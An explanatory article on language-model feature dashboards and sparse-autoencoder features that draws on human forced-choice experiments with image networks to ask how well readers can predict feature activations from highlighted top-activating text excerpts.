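# Do vision experiments on example images tell us how well people read top-activating text in language-model feature dashboards?

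## What is a feature dashboard, and how could one test whether people can read it?

A feature dashboard is a web page that shows what one internal component of a language model responds to. It displays the passages of text on which the component was most active, with the relevant words shaded, and the visitor works out what the passages have in common. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use dashboards because models have far too many components to examine by slower methods. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts dashboards for many models and lets visitors search over 50 million of them. One can measure how well people read dashboards, but the answer depends heavily on what "reading" means.

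### From neurons to features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers. A neuron is one position in that list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given token. A unit is any single component whose activation researchers study, such as a neuron in a language model or a channel in an image network.

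Studying neurons one at a time to find out what each responds to usually works badly, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. On Neuronpedia, an automatic label for the first neuron of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, includes both mentions of an NBA player and runs of repeated numerals.

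Superposition is the usual explanation for neurons with mixed meanings. A network has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each thing with its own combination of neurons, and every neuron takes part in many combinations. This does little harm as long as the things rarely occur together. But neurons can end up with mixed meanings even without superposition, as a toy case from Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose a model has one on/off neuron, and its text has four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron switches on for only one context, the model gets that context right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it switches on for two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training minimises loss, so it favours the neuron with two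 meanings.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few items from a much longer menu. Write $x$ for the list of activations at one token. The encoder computes, for each item $i$ on the menu,

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

where $W_e$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned numbers and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original list:

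$$x \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the fixed direction that item $i$ contributes when it is present, and $f_i(x)$ is how much of it to add. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the $f_i$, and the second penalty keeps most of them at zero on any one token. Each output $f_i$ is called a feature, or in some papers a latent. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely decomposes the activations of 512 neurons into 4,096 features.

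Researchers don't choose which features the autoencoder finds, so they have to work out afterwards what each one responds to. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a release of more than 400 autoencoders for the company's Gemma 2 models, contains over 30 million features.

### One page, panel by panel

According to *Announcing Neuronpedia*, Anthropic published dashboards with its autoencoders, Callum McDougall reproduced the design in a tool called SAE Vis, and Neuronpedia built its pages on that tool. Neuronpedia's page for feature 5621 at layer 12 of Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google chat model, is a fairly typical example.

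The main part of a feature dashboard is the panel of top-activating examples, the inputs from a dataset on which the feature's activation is highest. A program runs a fixed sample of text through the model, records the feature's activation on every token and sorts the passages by the highest value in each. Each excerpt is a short window of text, shaded darker where the activation is higher. The token with the highest activation is called the peak token. For example, Google DeepMind published a feature whose excerpts include "hot cakes", "rich like Croesus", "knock their socks off" and "hit the nail on the head", with the shading on "hot", "Croesus", "socks" and "nail". The company rightly hedges in its caption, calling the feature "apparently related to idioms".

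The sample for feature 5621 is 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The excerpts cannot show a use of the feature that never occurs in this sample. The autoencoder was trained on a different collection, OpenWebText. Dashboards for Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers the newer Gemma 3 models, use far more text. One Neuronpedia page for the smallest of those models uses 392,802 prompts of 256 tokens, or about 100 million tokens, from the Pile, a large mixed corpus. Another, for the 27-billion-parameter chat model, uses 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens from collections of chat transcripts. Two dashboards that look alike may therefore show excerpts from quite different kinds of writing, and a visitor who skips the configuration panel will not notice.

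The dashboard then gives statistics. Density is the share of tokens on which the feature is active, here 0.421%, or roughly one token in 240. If that rate holds across the sample, the feature was active on about 13,000 tokens. An activation histogram plots how often each level of activation occurs. The top excerpts all come from its far right end, so a visitor who reads twenty of them sees the feature's peak in each passage but very little of its weaker activity.

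Two lists of output tokens follow. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the lists show the tokens whose scores the feature would raise or lower most. They come from multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output weights, so they do not depend on the excerpts. For feature 5621, the promoted tokens include "renfer", "prosegu" and "compréhen", which look like the beginnings of French, Spanish or Italian words, and the suppressed tokens include "LinkedHashMap", a programming term.

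The automatic label, written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, described this same feature as mentions of cultural artefacts or events whose authenticity is in question. That has no obvious connection to the beginnings of Romance words. By contrast, Neuronpedia's page for a feature of Gemma 2 2B has the label "references to dogs and associated activities or characteristics", and all ten promoted tokens are spellings of "dog" or "dogs".

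The mismatch on feature 5621 does not prove that the label is wrong, because the token lists show only the feature's direct effect on the output. In a deep model, later layers can change the signal considerably. Bricken and colleagues could treat a feature's effect on the output as nearly linear because their model had a single layer. Still, a visitor cannot tell from the page which panel to trust.

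The label deserves the least trust of all the panels because it is an interpretation of the others. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, the site shows a feature's top activations to a language model and asks what the feature is about. Different models give different answers, and Neuronpedia displays four labels for one Gemma 2 feature. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled it as the Golden Gate landmark in San Francisco, while GPT-4o mini and two Gemini models labelled it as the word "Golden" in the names of awards or sports teams. The promoted tokens include "rod" and "retriever", which suggests the feature is about the word rather than the bridge. Neuronpedia acknowledges that its labelling fails in many cases. For another feature, which has no recorded activations and a density of 0.000%, the label is a sentence from GPT-4 Turbo saying that the neuron did not activate on anything.

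Many pages also have a box where visitors can type new text and see the activations. *Announcing Neuronpedia* says this is included because top-activating examples can mislead.

### What a reader might be able to do

Suppose a visitor looks at the excerpts with the hot cakes and the socks and concludes that the feature is about idioms. An experimenter could ask whether the excerpts look coherent, meaning that they seem to share a theme. The experimenter could also ask the visitor to predict where the feature will be active in text that isn't on the page, which is called forward prediction. Finally, the visitor could predict how the activation will change if somebody edits the text, or how the model's output will change if somebody switches the feature off or turns it up.

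Coherence is by far the easiest to ask about, since it takes only a rating, but researchers want prediction. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. They also treat describing a component and validating the description as separate steps. On that view, a reader who finds a dashboard page coherent has an untested hypothesis.

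The hypothesis may fail on new text even if the excerpts share a theme, partly because several descriptions can fit the same excerpts. On Neuronpedia, two language models labelled one feature from an excerpt containing the words "study population was non-consecutively included". One model answered "con" and the other "science/tech". Both labels fit the excerpt, but only the first implies that the feature will activate on the word "convent" in a novel. A description can also identify the right subject but be too broad or too narrow. The research group EleutherAI uses the example of a feature for the word "stop". A description that is too broad covers the real activations but also many cases where the feature doesn't activate. One that is too narrow, such as "stop" only after "don't", is right when it applies but misses the other activations.

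Another problem is that the excerpts show only the text that activates a feature most strongly. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature for Arabic script, a very clear case. When its activation was above 5, 98% of the tokens were Arabic script, but when it was barely active, only 25% were. In a random sample, the feature also missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic "the", and a different Arabic feature was active on exactly those tokens. Although "Arabic script" is a good description of this feature, someone who relied on it would get those tokens wrong. In a worse case, researchers studying BERT, an older language model, found sentences that suggested one meaning for a unit in one corpus and a different meaning in another.

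Readers need still more information to predict how a feature's activation will change when the text is edited. Real excerpts differ from one another in many ways at once, so they seldom show which property matters. If the idiom feature really is about idioms, it probably would not stay active on "socks" in a sentence about laundry, but four excerpts containing idioms can't confirm that. Confirming it requires measuring the feature's activation on the edited sentence.

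Changing a feature tests whether it affects the model's output. An autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on what the model does with them, so Bricken and colleagues point out that its features could in theory reflect patterns in the training data that are irrelevant to how the network functions. When they set the Arabic feature to zero in one example, the model got worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and better at predicting a full stop. They also held the feature at its highest observed value while the model generated text, and the effect again matched their interpretation. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the same kind of steering with a feature for cats. In these cases, experiments were needed to confirm that the excerpts had suggested the right interpretation.

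### Forced choice and the correction for guessing

The simplest test of forward prediction, showing people a random new token and asking whether the feature is active on it, would be a bad one. Feature 5621 is off on more than 99.5% of tokens, so a participant who had never seen the dashboard could be right more than 99.5% of the time by always answering "no".

A two-alternative forced choice avoids the problem. The participant first sees reference examples, which serve as the explanation of the unit, and then two new query examples. One query example activates the unit strongly and the other does not, and the participant must pick the one that does. Always giving the same answer no longer helps, because the right answer is equally likely to be on either side. Someone who learned nothing from the references will score about 50%, which is chance.

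Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualizations*, ran this test on an image network, with strongly and weakly activating images as references. They note that the task amounts to choosing the query image that looks more like the strongly activating references. A participant can therefore do well without being able to name what the unit responds to. A participant can also call a page coherent and then do badly. A text version would replace the images with text excerpts.

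Raw accuracy is awkward to compare across tasks, because 60% means one thing when guessing gives 50% and another when guessing gives 20%. There is a standard correction, and it has a simple derivation. Suppose the participant knows the answer on a fraction $k$ of the trials and guesses on the others. With $c$ for the chance level, the accuracy will be $p = k + (1-k)c$. Solving for $k$ gives the chance-corrected score:

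$$k = \frac{p - c}{1 - c}$$

The corrected score is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect record. In the image experiment, participants were right 92% of the time with natural images as references and 82% with synthetic ones, which a computer had optimised to activate the unit. The corrected scores are 0.84 and 0.64, so a gap of 10 percentage points in accuracy becomes a gap of 0.20 in the corrected score. In an intruder task, the participant looks for the one example in a set that does not activate the unit. With five examples, chance is 20%, so an accuracy of 60% gives a corrected score of 0.5, compared with 0.2 in a two-way choice.

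The derivation is a bit crude, since people often partly know an answer. The correction also doesn't account for a larger source of variation, the choice of the query that does not activate the unit. If the Arabic feature were tested with a passage of Arabic against a passage of English, anyone who can tell the two scripts apart would score almost perfectly. If both queries were Arabic words and the feature stayed off for one of them, most participants would probably do little better than guess. Both are fair tests of forward prediction on the same feature from the same excerpts, but the corrected score could be near 1 on the first and near 0 on the second.

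## What did the experiments with example images find?

People who have seen a unit's top-activating photographs are very good at predicting which of two new photographs will activate it more, as long as one comes from the top of the unit's range and the other from the bottom. They do much worse with less extreme photographs. When they have to predict the effect of covering part of a photograph, they do only a little better than people who have seen no examples. Most of this evidence comes from one group of researchers in Tübingen, who reused the same basic task for several years, so their results are fairly easy to compare, but any fault in the task affects all of them.

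### Choosing between two photographs

The forced-choice experiment in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* began as a test of synthetic images, with real photographs only as a baseline. Borowski and colleagues used Inception V1, also known as GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each unit was a channel, which produces a number at every position in an image, and the researchers averaged those numbers to get one activation per photograph. For each unit, they ranked 50,000 photographs by activation and took examples from both ends. The strongly activating query was always among the top 110. Photographs from the bottom end produced negative activations, because the researchers measured them before the step that removes negative values.

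In the first experiment, ten people who knew this kind of network judged 45 units in a darkened laboratory. They had unlimited time and saw the right answer after every trial. With references, they saw nine strongly activating images on one side of the screen and nine weakly activating ones on the other. They scored 92% when the references were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images. Without references they scored close to chance, so they could not reliably work out the answer from the query photographs alone.

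Photographs also made people more confident than synthetic images did, and about 3.7 seconds faster on the trials they got right, even though the synthetic images activated the units roughly ten times as strongly. An image can apparently activate a unit very strongly and still be a poor guide to which photographs activate it.

Photographs also helped people more than synthetic images outside the laboratory. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, repeated the comparison online with 260 paid participants and a subset of the same units. Accuracy was 84% with photographs and 65% with synthetic images. Corrected for chance, the score for photographs was 0.68 online, down from 0.84 in the laboratory. Each online participant completed only nine main trials, so they had much less time to get used to the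 task.

Borowski and colleagues ran a second laboratory experiment, with 23 participants and 80 units, to find out how many references people need. Accuracy was 73% with a single strongly activating photograph and 91% with nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. The corrected scores are 0.46 and 0.82, so one photograph gave a bit more than half the benefit of eighteen. With synthetic images, accuracy rose much less, from 64% to 72%. Showing more references and adding weakly activating ones both tended to help, though not every difference was statistically significant.

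The weakly activating references can let participants choose correctly without any idea of what the unit responds to. A few participants in the first experiment said that they worked by exclusion. If one query clearly resembled the weakly activating images, they picked the other one. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how well people do by exclusion alone. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000, and left the weakly activating ones in place. If participants had relied only on the strong examples, their scores should have fallen to 50%. They scored 60.0% on units from one network (62 participants, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% on units from another (46 participants, 1,840 trials). So exclusion explains some of the success in this kind of task, but far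 from all of it.

The second experiment found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.44) between ten people who knew about image networks and thirteen who didn't and were told only that a computer program had "favorite images". With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a gap of a few percentage points, but probably not a large one.

The researchers also tested whether published examples make the method look better than it is, since authors tend to show the units that look most interpretable. They compared nine units hand-picked for looking interpretable with 36 chosen at random. People did slightly better on the hand-picked ones. The difference was significant when the researchers pooled photographs and synthetic images (p = 0.035), but not for either type alone. With only nine hand-picked units, the evidence is weak, but it suggests that hand-picking matters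 less than one might fear.

Results for individual units varied a lot more. The easiest units had references with clear object parts or shapes. On the hardest unit for photographs, four of ten people were right, although nine of the ten were right with synthetic images of the same unit. Difficult units tended to have very varied references, depend on a small detail such as an eye, or respond to something people have no ordinary concept for. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when participants found the right image, and they don't know how the participants did it.

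Synthetic images could help people without seeming intuitive. When participants rated how well the synthetic images of three hand-picked units explained the corresponding photographs, their ratings varied widely and averaged near neutral. Yet people performed well above chance with the same kind of image.

### Covering part of a photograph

A participant can choose correctly between two photographs for the wrong reason. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes, and its top photographs all show dogs' faces. A participant who picks a photograph of a dog over one of a teapot will be right, whether they think the unit responds to eyes, snouts or fur. Distinguishing these explanations requires changing the photograph and seeing how the activation changes.

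In the main experiment by Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, a forced-choice task, participants saw two copies of the same strongly activating photograph, each with a square covering a different part. In one copy the square sat where it reduced the unit's activation the most, and in the other it sat where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. Recognising the subject of the photograph, such as a dog, didn't help because it was the same in both copies. Participants had to know which part of the picture drove the unit, which is why the researchers call the task a test of causal understanding.

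Each square was 90 pixels wide, 40% of the width of the image, and covered about 16% of its area. The researchers tested 18 units from Inception V1 in five conditions, with 50 online participants in each. One group saw no reference images. The other four groups saw nine synthetic images, nine photographs, a mixture of the two, or nine photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that most affected the unit's activation.

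People were right 60% of the time without references and 66% to 68% of the time with them. The kind of reference made no significant difference. The two lead authors, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores.

People were right 60% of the time without references, so they can guess quite a lot about a unit they know nothing about. Image classifiers tend to respond to prominent objects, so covering the sky usually does less harm than covering the animal. The researchers tested two mechanical rules based on this idea, neither of which uses any information about the unit. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was right 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the copy in which the square covered the plainer area.

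The references added only 3 to 5 points over these rules, and 6 to 8 points over having no references. If we treat 60% as the chance level and 67% as a typical result, the corrected score is (0.67 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or about 0.18. Nine examples therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between knowing nothing about the unit and getting every trial right.

The blurred photographs are perhaps the most instructive condition. The blurring showed people which patch was important, rather like shading in a text excerpt, but they did no better than with whole photographs.

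There are reasons not to read too much into the average. The squares were sometimes too coarse to isolate the relevant detail. In some pairs, the two copies produced fairly similar activations, and accuracy tended to be higher when the activations differed more. A few units were much easier than the rest, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black. But accuracy for most units was at or just above chance, even though the researchers had started from the photographs that activated each unit most.

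A newer kind of synthetic image seems to help more. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called MACO. Any image is a sum of broad and fine waves of light and dark. MACO fixes the strength of each wave at its average in real photographs and adjusts only the waves' positions. This keeps out much of the fine-grained noise that spoils synthetic images for large networks.

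Fel and colleagues tested the images with the covered-photograph task and three networks. They recruited 191 people and analysed 174, after dropping 17 who had scored significantly below chance, which will have raised the averages slightly. One group saw no references, one saw images made with the older method, and two each saw a version of the MACO images. Compared with no references, one MACO version roughly doubled the odds of a right answer and the other multiplied them by about 2.5. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without references would be right about 75% or 79% of the time with the MACO images. Results with the older synthetic images were not significantly better than with no references.

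These gains look much larger than the ones from 2021, but the units were also much easier to explain. They came from the output layer, where each unit stands for a named class, such as peacock, broccoli or hot dog. Once participants recognise a peacock in the references, they only need to choose the copy in which the peacock is easier to see. The units in the 2021 experiment came from inside the network and had no such names. The MACO study also had no condition with real photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO images are better than ordinary examples.

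In a pilot for this study with 42 participants, Fel and colleagues placed the squares by the 2021 rule. Even participants without references were right 83% of the time, because one of the squares often landed on the background. The researchers then moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object. Under the 2021 rule, accuracy without references had thus been 60% on one set of units and photographs and 83% on another. A score of 80% on a task like this could therefore mean that the examples helped a lot or not at all, and researchers can tell which only by testing a group without references.

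### Nine networks, and less extreme photographs

The photograph results described so far all come from Inception V1, a small network by later standards. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the same choice between two photographs to test nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images.

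The researchers had some reason to expect that scale would help, because a larger network has more units and might not need to represent several meanings with each one.

The study is by far the largest of its kind. It covered 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks. The checks removed people who failed obvious trials, rushed, took far too long or nearly always chose the same position on the screen. They also removed repeat participants, who account for about 10,600 of the rejected responses. Each unit received answers from 30 different people, which is enough for good averages over a network, but a single unit's score can easily be off by 7 or 8 percentage points by chance.

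With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time on every network, which is a corrected score of 0.6. They did no better on larger networks or on networks trained on more data, and most differences between networks were not significant. They scored slightly lower on the most recent designs tested than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The researchers designed the study to detect gaps of about 10 points, so smaller differences may well exist. People also did better with photographs than with synthetic images on all seven networks for which the researchers had both.

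Colin and colleagues dispute one of these comparisons. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, had scored 83%, and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, had scored 80%. Their experiment on exclusion used these same two networks, and ResNet-50 had the higher baseline, 60.0% against 53.6%. After subtracting the baselines they put the transformer ahead, by about 26 points to 23. But subtraction ignores the fact that a network with a higher baseline has less room for improvement. The standard correction gives

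$$\frac{0.83 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} \approx 0.58 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.80 - 0.536}{1 - 0.536} \approx 0.57$$

which is a tie. So the original lead of ResNet-50 disappears, but the ranking doesn't really reverse, and the conclusion that the networks hardly differ comes out stronger.

The most important result of the 2023 study comes from varying the query photographs. The main experiment, like the earlier ones, took them from the extremes of each unit's activations, which the researchers describe as making the task as easy as possible. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel then repeated the test for two of the nine networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on 400 million captioned images. They kept the reference photographs at the extremes but took the strongly activating queries from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, then the 95th and finally the 85th, and moved the weakly activating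 queries up from the bottom in the same way.

Even a photograph at the 99th percentile ranks far below the strongly activating references, which came from about the top 180 photographs. The training part of ImageNet has about 1.28 million photographs, so roughly 12,800 of them activate the unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile. The number is 64,000 at the 95th percentile and 192,000 at the 85th.

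With photographs as references, people's accuracy dropped steeply between the extremes and the 99th percentile, then fell further at the harder levels. With synthetic references, they were already close to guessing at the 99th percentile. Nearly every unit became harder, but by different amounts, and a high score at the extremes was a poor guide to how much accuracy would remain. By an oversight, the researchers did not use exactly the same units at every level, but they found the same decline in the 63 units that all levels shared.

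Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel plotted the activations of 15 randomly chosen units. Each plot has a single hump that tapers off smoothly, so they expect a unit to behave in much the same way at the 95th percentile as at the top. This matters for whether the harder test is fair. If a unit had a large hump for ordinary photographs and a small, separate one at the very top, it might be doing something different in each. The references would all come from the small hump and the queries from the large one, and people could hardly learn about the large hump from examples of the small one.

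This argument has two weaknesses. The 15 units belong to GoogLeNet, which is not one of the two networks in the harder test. And a single smooth hump doesn't show that a unit has a single meaning. If a unit responds strongly to dogs and a little less strongly to car wheels, the two sets of activations could overlap and add up to one smooth tail, with only dogs at the very top. Bricken and colleagues saw something similar in the weak activations of their Arabic feature.

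Still, the test seems fair for a different reason. If the unit does respond to wheels, someone who has learned only about dogs is missing part of what it does, and the test is meant to reveal such gaps.

The cause of the drop is less clear. People may have done worse because the top photographs don't represent the rest of the unit's behaviour. But queries at the 85th and 15th percentiles also differ less in activation than queries from the extremes, so minor details of the photographs are more likely to determine which one activates the unit more. Separating these explanations would require giving some participants references from the same middle range as the queries. If they did much better, the top examples would be the cause. The study had no such condition, and it tested only two closely related networks, so the size of the drop on other networks is unknown.

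Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also looked for properties that make a unit easy to read. They found no meaningful relation between people's accuracy and either how rarely a unit was active or how concentrated its activation was within the image. They released all the responses so that others could develop automatic scores that imitate human judgements.

### Sparse-autoencoder features in image networks

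The units in these experiments were ordinary parts of image networks, whereas most language-model dashboards show features from sparse autoencoders. Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on image networks, and people might find those features easier to predict. The human studies from 2025 and 2026 only partly address this, because their participants did tasks other than prediction.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), annotators saw two grids, each with the 16 photographs that most activated one unit, and chose the grid that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority of three annotators decided the result. This forced choice measured coherence, and annotators did not have to predict activations. Its main purpose was to check an automatic score against human opinion. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse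 Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) has no user study and instead compares features with concepts that people had already labelled in the images.

Colin and colleagues' 2026 study comes closest to testing prediction. In 2024 they had used a similar forced choice with convolutional networks and concluded that testing individual neurons can hide differences between networks, because superposition affects some networks more than others. In 2026 they dropped the forced choice because people can solve it by elimination. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Two were classifiers trained on labelled photographs, and the other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, were general-purpose models.

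Participants saw a MACO image of a feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps that marked where in each photograph the feature was active. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The study covered about 6,000 features, and the analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

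The score for a click depends on how active the feature is at that point compared with the rest of the photograph. Let $p$ be the share of the photograph that is less active than the clicked point, and $p_\mu$ the share that is less active than the average. Then

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{2} + \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{2(1 - p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

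A click on the most active point scores 1, and a click on a point of average activity scores 0.5. Colin and colleagues call 0.5 chance, which isn't quite right, because random clicking would score $0.75 - 0.5p_\mu$ on average, where $p_\mu$ is the share of the photograph with below-average activity. If the feature is active in only one small spot, $p_\mu$ is high and random clicking scores less than 0.5. The table gives the click scores multiplied by 100, along with the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

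| Model | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, classifier | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, smaller classifier | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People could locate the features of all six models fairly well. They did best on the larger classifier and worse on all four general-purpose models of about the same size. As in the 2023 study, more capable models were not easier to interpret.

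People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which they located worst and agreed on least. In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, confident answers were more accurate on almost all networks when the references were photographs. So confidence may be a reasonable guide to accuracy when people choose between two images, but a bad one when they describe a feature in words.

Colin and colleagues also found that people did better on models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas (a rank correlation of 0.91 with the click score). The 2023 study found no such relation, but it compared units within each network and used a different task. The new correlation is based on the averages of six models. It may also partly reflect the task, since it is easier to point at something with a definite location.

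The study leaves two gaps for readers of dashboards. It did not test ordinary neurons alongside the features, so it can't show that sparse autoencoders make units easier to predict. Also, participants in the clicking task only had to say where in the new photograph the feature was active, and never had to decide whether it was active at all.

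## How does a highlighted text excerpt differ from an example image?

A highlighted excerpt shows where a unit was active more precisely than an example image does, but it often shows less of what caused the activation. In the forced-choice experiments, each photograph had one activation for the whole picture, and whatever raised it was somewhere in that picture. A text feature has a separate activation at every token, and the words that raised it may be unhighlighted, far from the highlighted text, or missing from the excerpt. Text also differs from images in that most of it doesn't activate a given feature at all, it takes longer to take in than a picture, and web pages are often copies of one another.

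### The shading marks a place, not a cause

Like a language-model feature, a channel in a convolutional image network has an activation at every position, before researchers average them. Each activation depends only on the patch of the image around its position, so a map of the activations shows at least roughly which part of the image caused them. But a language model's attention layers can copy information from any earlier token to the current one, so a feature can be active on a word that contributes almost nothing to the activation.

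*DePass* (2025) introduces a method for splitting a feature's activation at one token into contributions from the tokens up to that point. In one example, a feature in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has the label "climate change and its associated impacts". In a passage about climate change and urban planning, its activation on the word "environmental" was 7.5. The word "climate", 21 tokens earlier, contributed 9.4, and "environmental" itself contributed −0.7. Someone who saw only the end of the passage would probably conclude that the feature was about the environment in general and expect it to be active on "environmental" in a sentence about office noise.

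The split is sometimes more even. A feature for economics had an activation of 15.1 on "economic", of which 5.9 came from "economics" near the start of the passage and 4.9 from "economic" itself. These are a few chosen cases. Because the method holds the model's attention pattern fixed, it can identify which tokens supplied the information but not why the model drew on them.

For autoencoders trained on the output of an attention layer, the split is simple enough to write down. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, use the fact that this output is a weighted sum over the current and earlier tokens. Leaving out constant terms, and with a single attention head, the activation at token $t$ before the ReLU step is

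$$f^{\text{pre}}(t) = \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\,(w \cdot v_s)$$

where $v_s$ is the information available from token $s$, $A_{ts}$ is the weight the layer gives it, and $w$ holds the feature's encoder weights. Each term is the contribution of one source token. (With several heads, one adds up the heads as well.)

One feature they studied, in a two-layer model, is active on a token if that token appeared earlier followed by "board". In a passage that has already mentioned a blackboard, the feature is active on the next "black". An ordinary dashboard would shade "black" in that excerpt and a different word in the next one, but it would leave "board" unshaded, although both excerpts contain it. When the activation was above 5, earlier instances of "board" explained over 99.9% of the variance. Another feature was active throughout questions beginning with "Which". When its activation was above 2,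 the word "Which" explained over 95% of the variance, although the shaded words were the ones after it.

Kissane and colleagues show each excerpt twice, once with the active token shaded and once with its main source token shaded. This helps a lot, but the source token may not be the original cause, because earlier layers may have copied information into it from elsewhere.

The sharp patch in each blurred photograph from the 2021 experiment was closer to this second kind of shading because it marked a cause, which ordinary dashboards don't do.

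For many features, though, the shaded word causes the activation. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that a single token was enough to activate 76% of features. EleutherAI tested this more directly on GPT-2 features that are active on only a few distinct tokens. It placed each of those tokens among 19 random ones to see whether the feature still activated, and in the early layers a substantial share of all the features sampled passed. These features are among the easiest to read from their shading. By contrast, *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark with 205 hand-picked features, has a category for features that depend on the whole passage, such as a cue that the text is fiction. The peak token of such a feature might be any word in the passage.

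The shading also stops more abruptly than the underlying signal. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a signal along a feature's direction often continues after the tokens on which the feature is active, and fades more slowly in real documents than in shuffled ones. An unshaded word next to a shaded one may therefore have come close to activating the feature, but the page doesn't show this.

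### Text after the peak token

Most current language models process text from left to right, so text after the peak token cannot affect the activation there. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a language model to check feature labels and tell it that following text "cannot cause an activation". The excerpts they give it still include up to 18 tokens on each side of the peak. Dashboards usually show text on both sides too, but without this warning.

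The model computes a feature's activation at a word from the text up to that word, but a reader also sees the text that follows and can easily use it, mistakenly, to explain the activation. Suppose a feature is active on "bank" and the excerpt continues "of the river". The reader may conclude that the feature is about rivers, but if the earlier text didn't settle which kind of bank was meant, the feature cannot have been responding to that meaning. Participants in the vision experiments couldn't make this mistake, because an image has no before and after.

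*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes features of Claude 3 Sonnet that are active at particular positions in a list, whatever the items are. They are not active on the first line, probably because the text available to the model doesn't indicate a list until the second line begins. A person who sees the whole list at once, and correctly understands that the feature is about lists, would still wrongly expect it to be active on the first line.

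Text after the shading can still help explain a feature. The "board" feature, for example, mainly raises the score of "board" as the next token, so the following word is often a good clue to what the feature does. For features that are easier to describe by their effect on the output, that word may be more informative than the shaded one. But it is evidence about the model's prediction, and a reader who thinks it caused the activation will look for the wrong thing in new text.

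### When the cause is outside the excerpt

Researchers cut excerpts to different lengths. Meng and colleagues show at most 37 tokens, while *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences of 32. Shorter excerpts are easier to read but more likely to omit the text that caused the activation.

The best evidence on how often this happens comes from *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025), a study mainly of how reliably features activate on new text resembling their excerpts. Tian, Tian and Hu ran 2 million tokens through a model in sequences of 128 and cut a 21-token excerpt centered on each activating token. Each feature got fifteen excerpts, ten from the top of its activation range. When they ran the excerpts through the model on their own, many features were no longer active on them.

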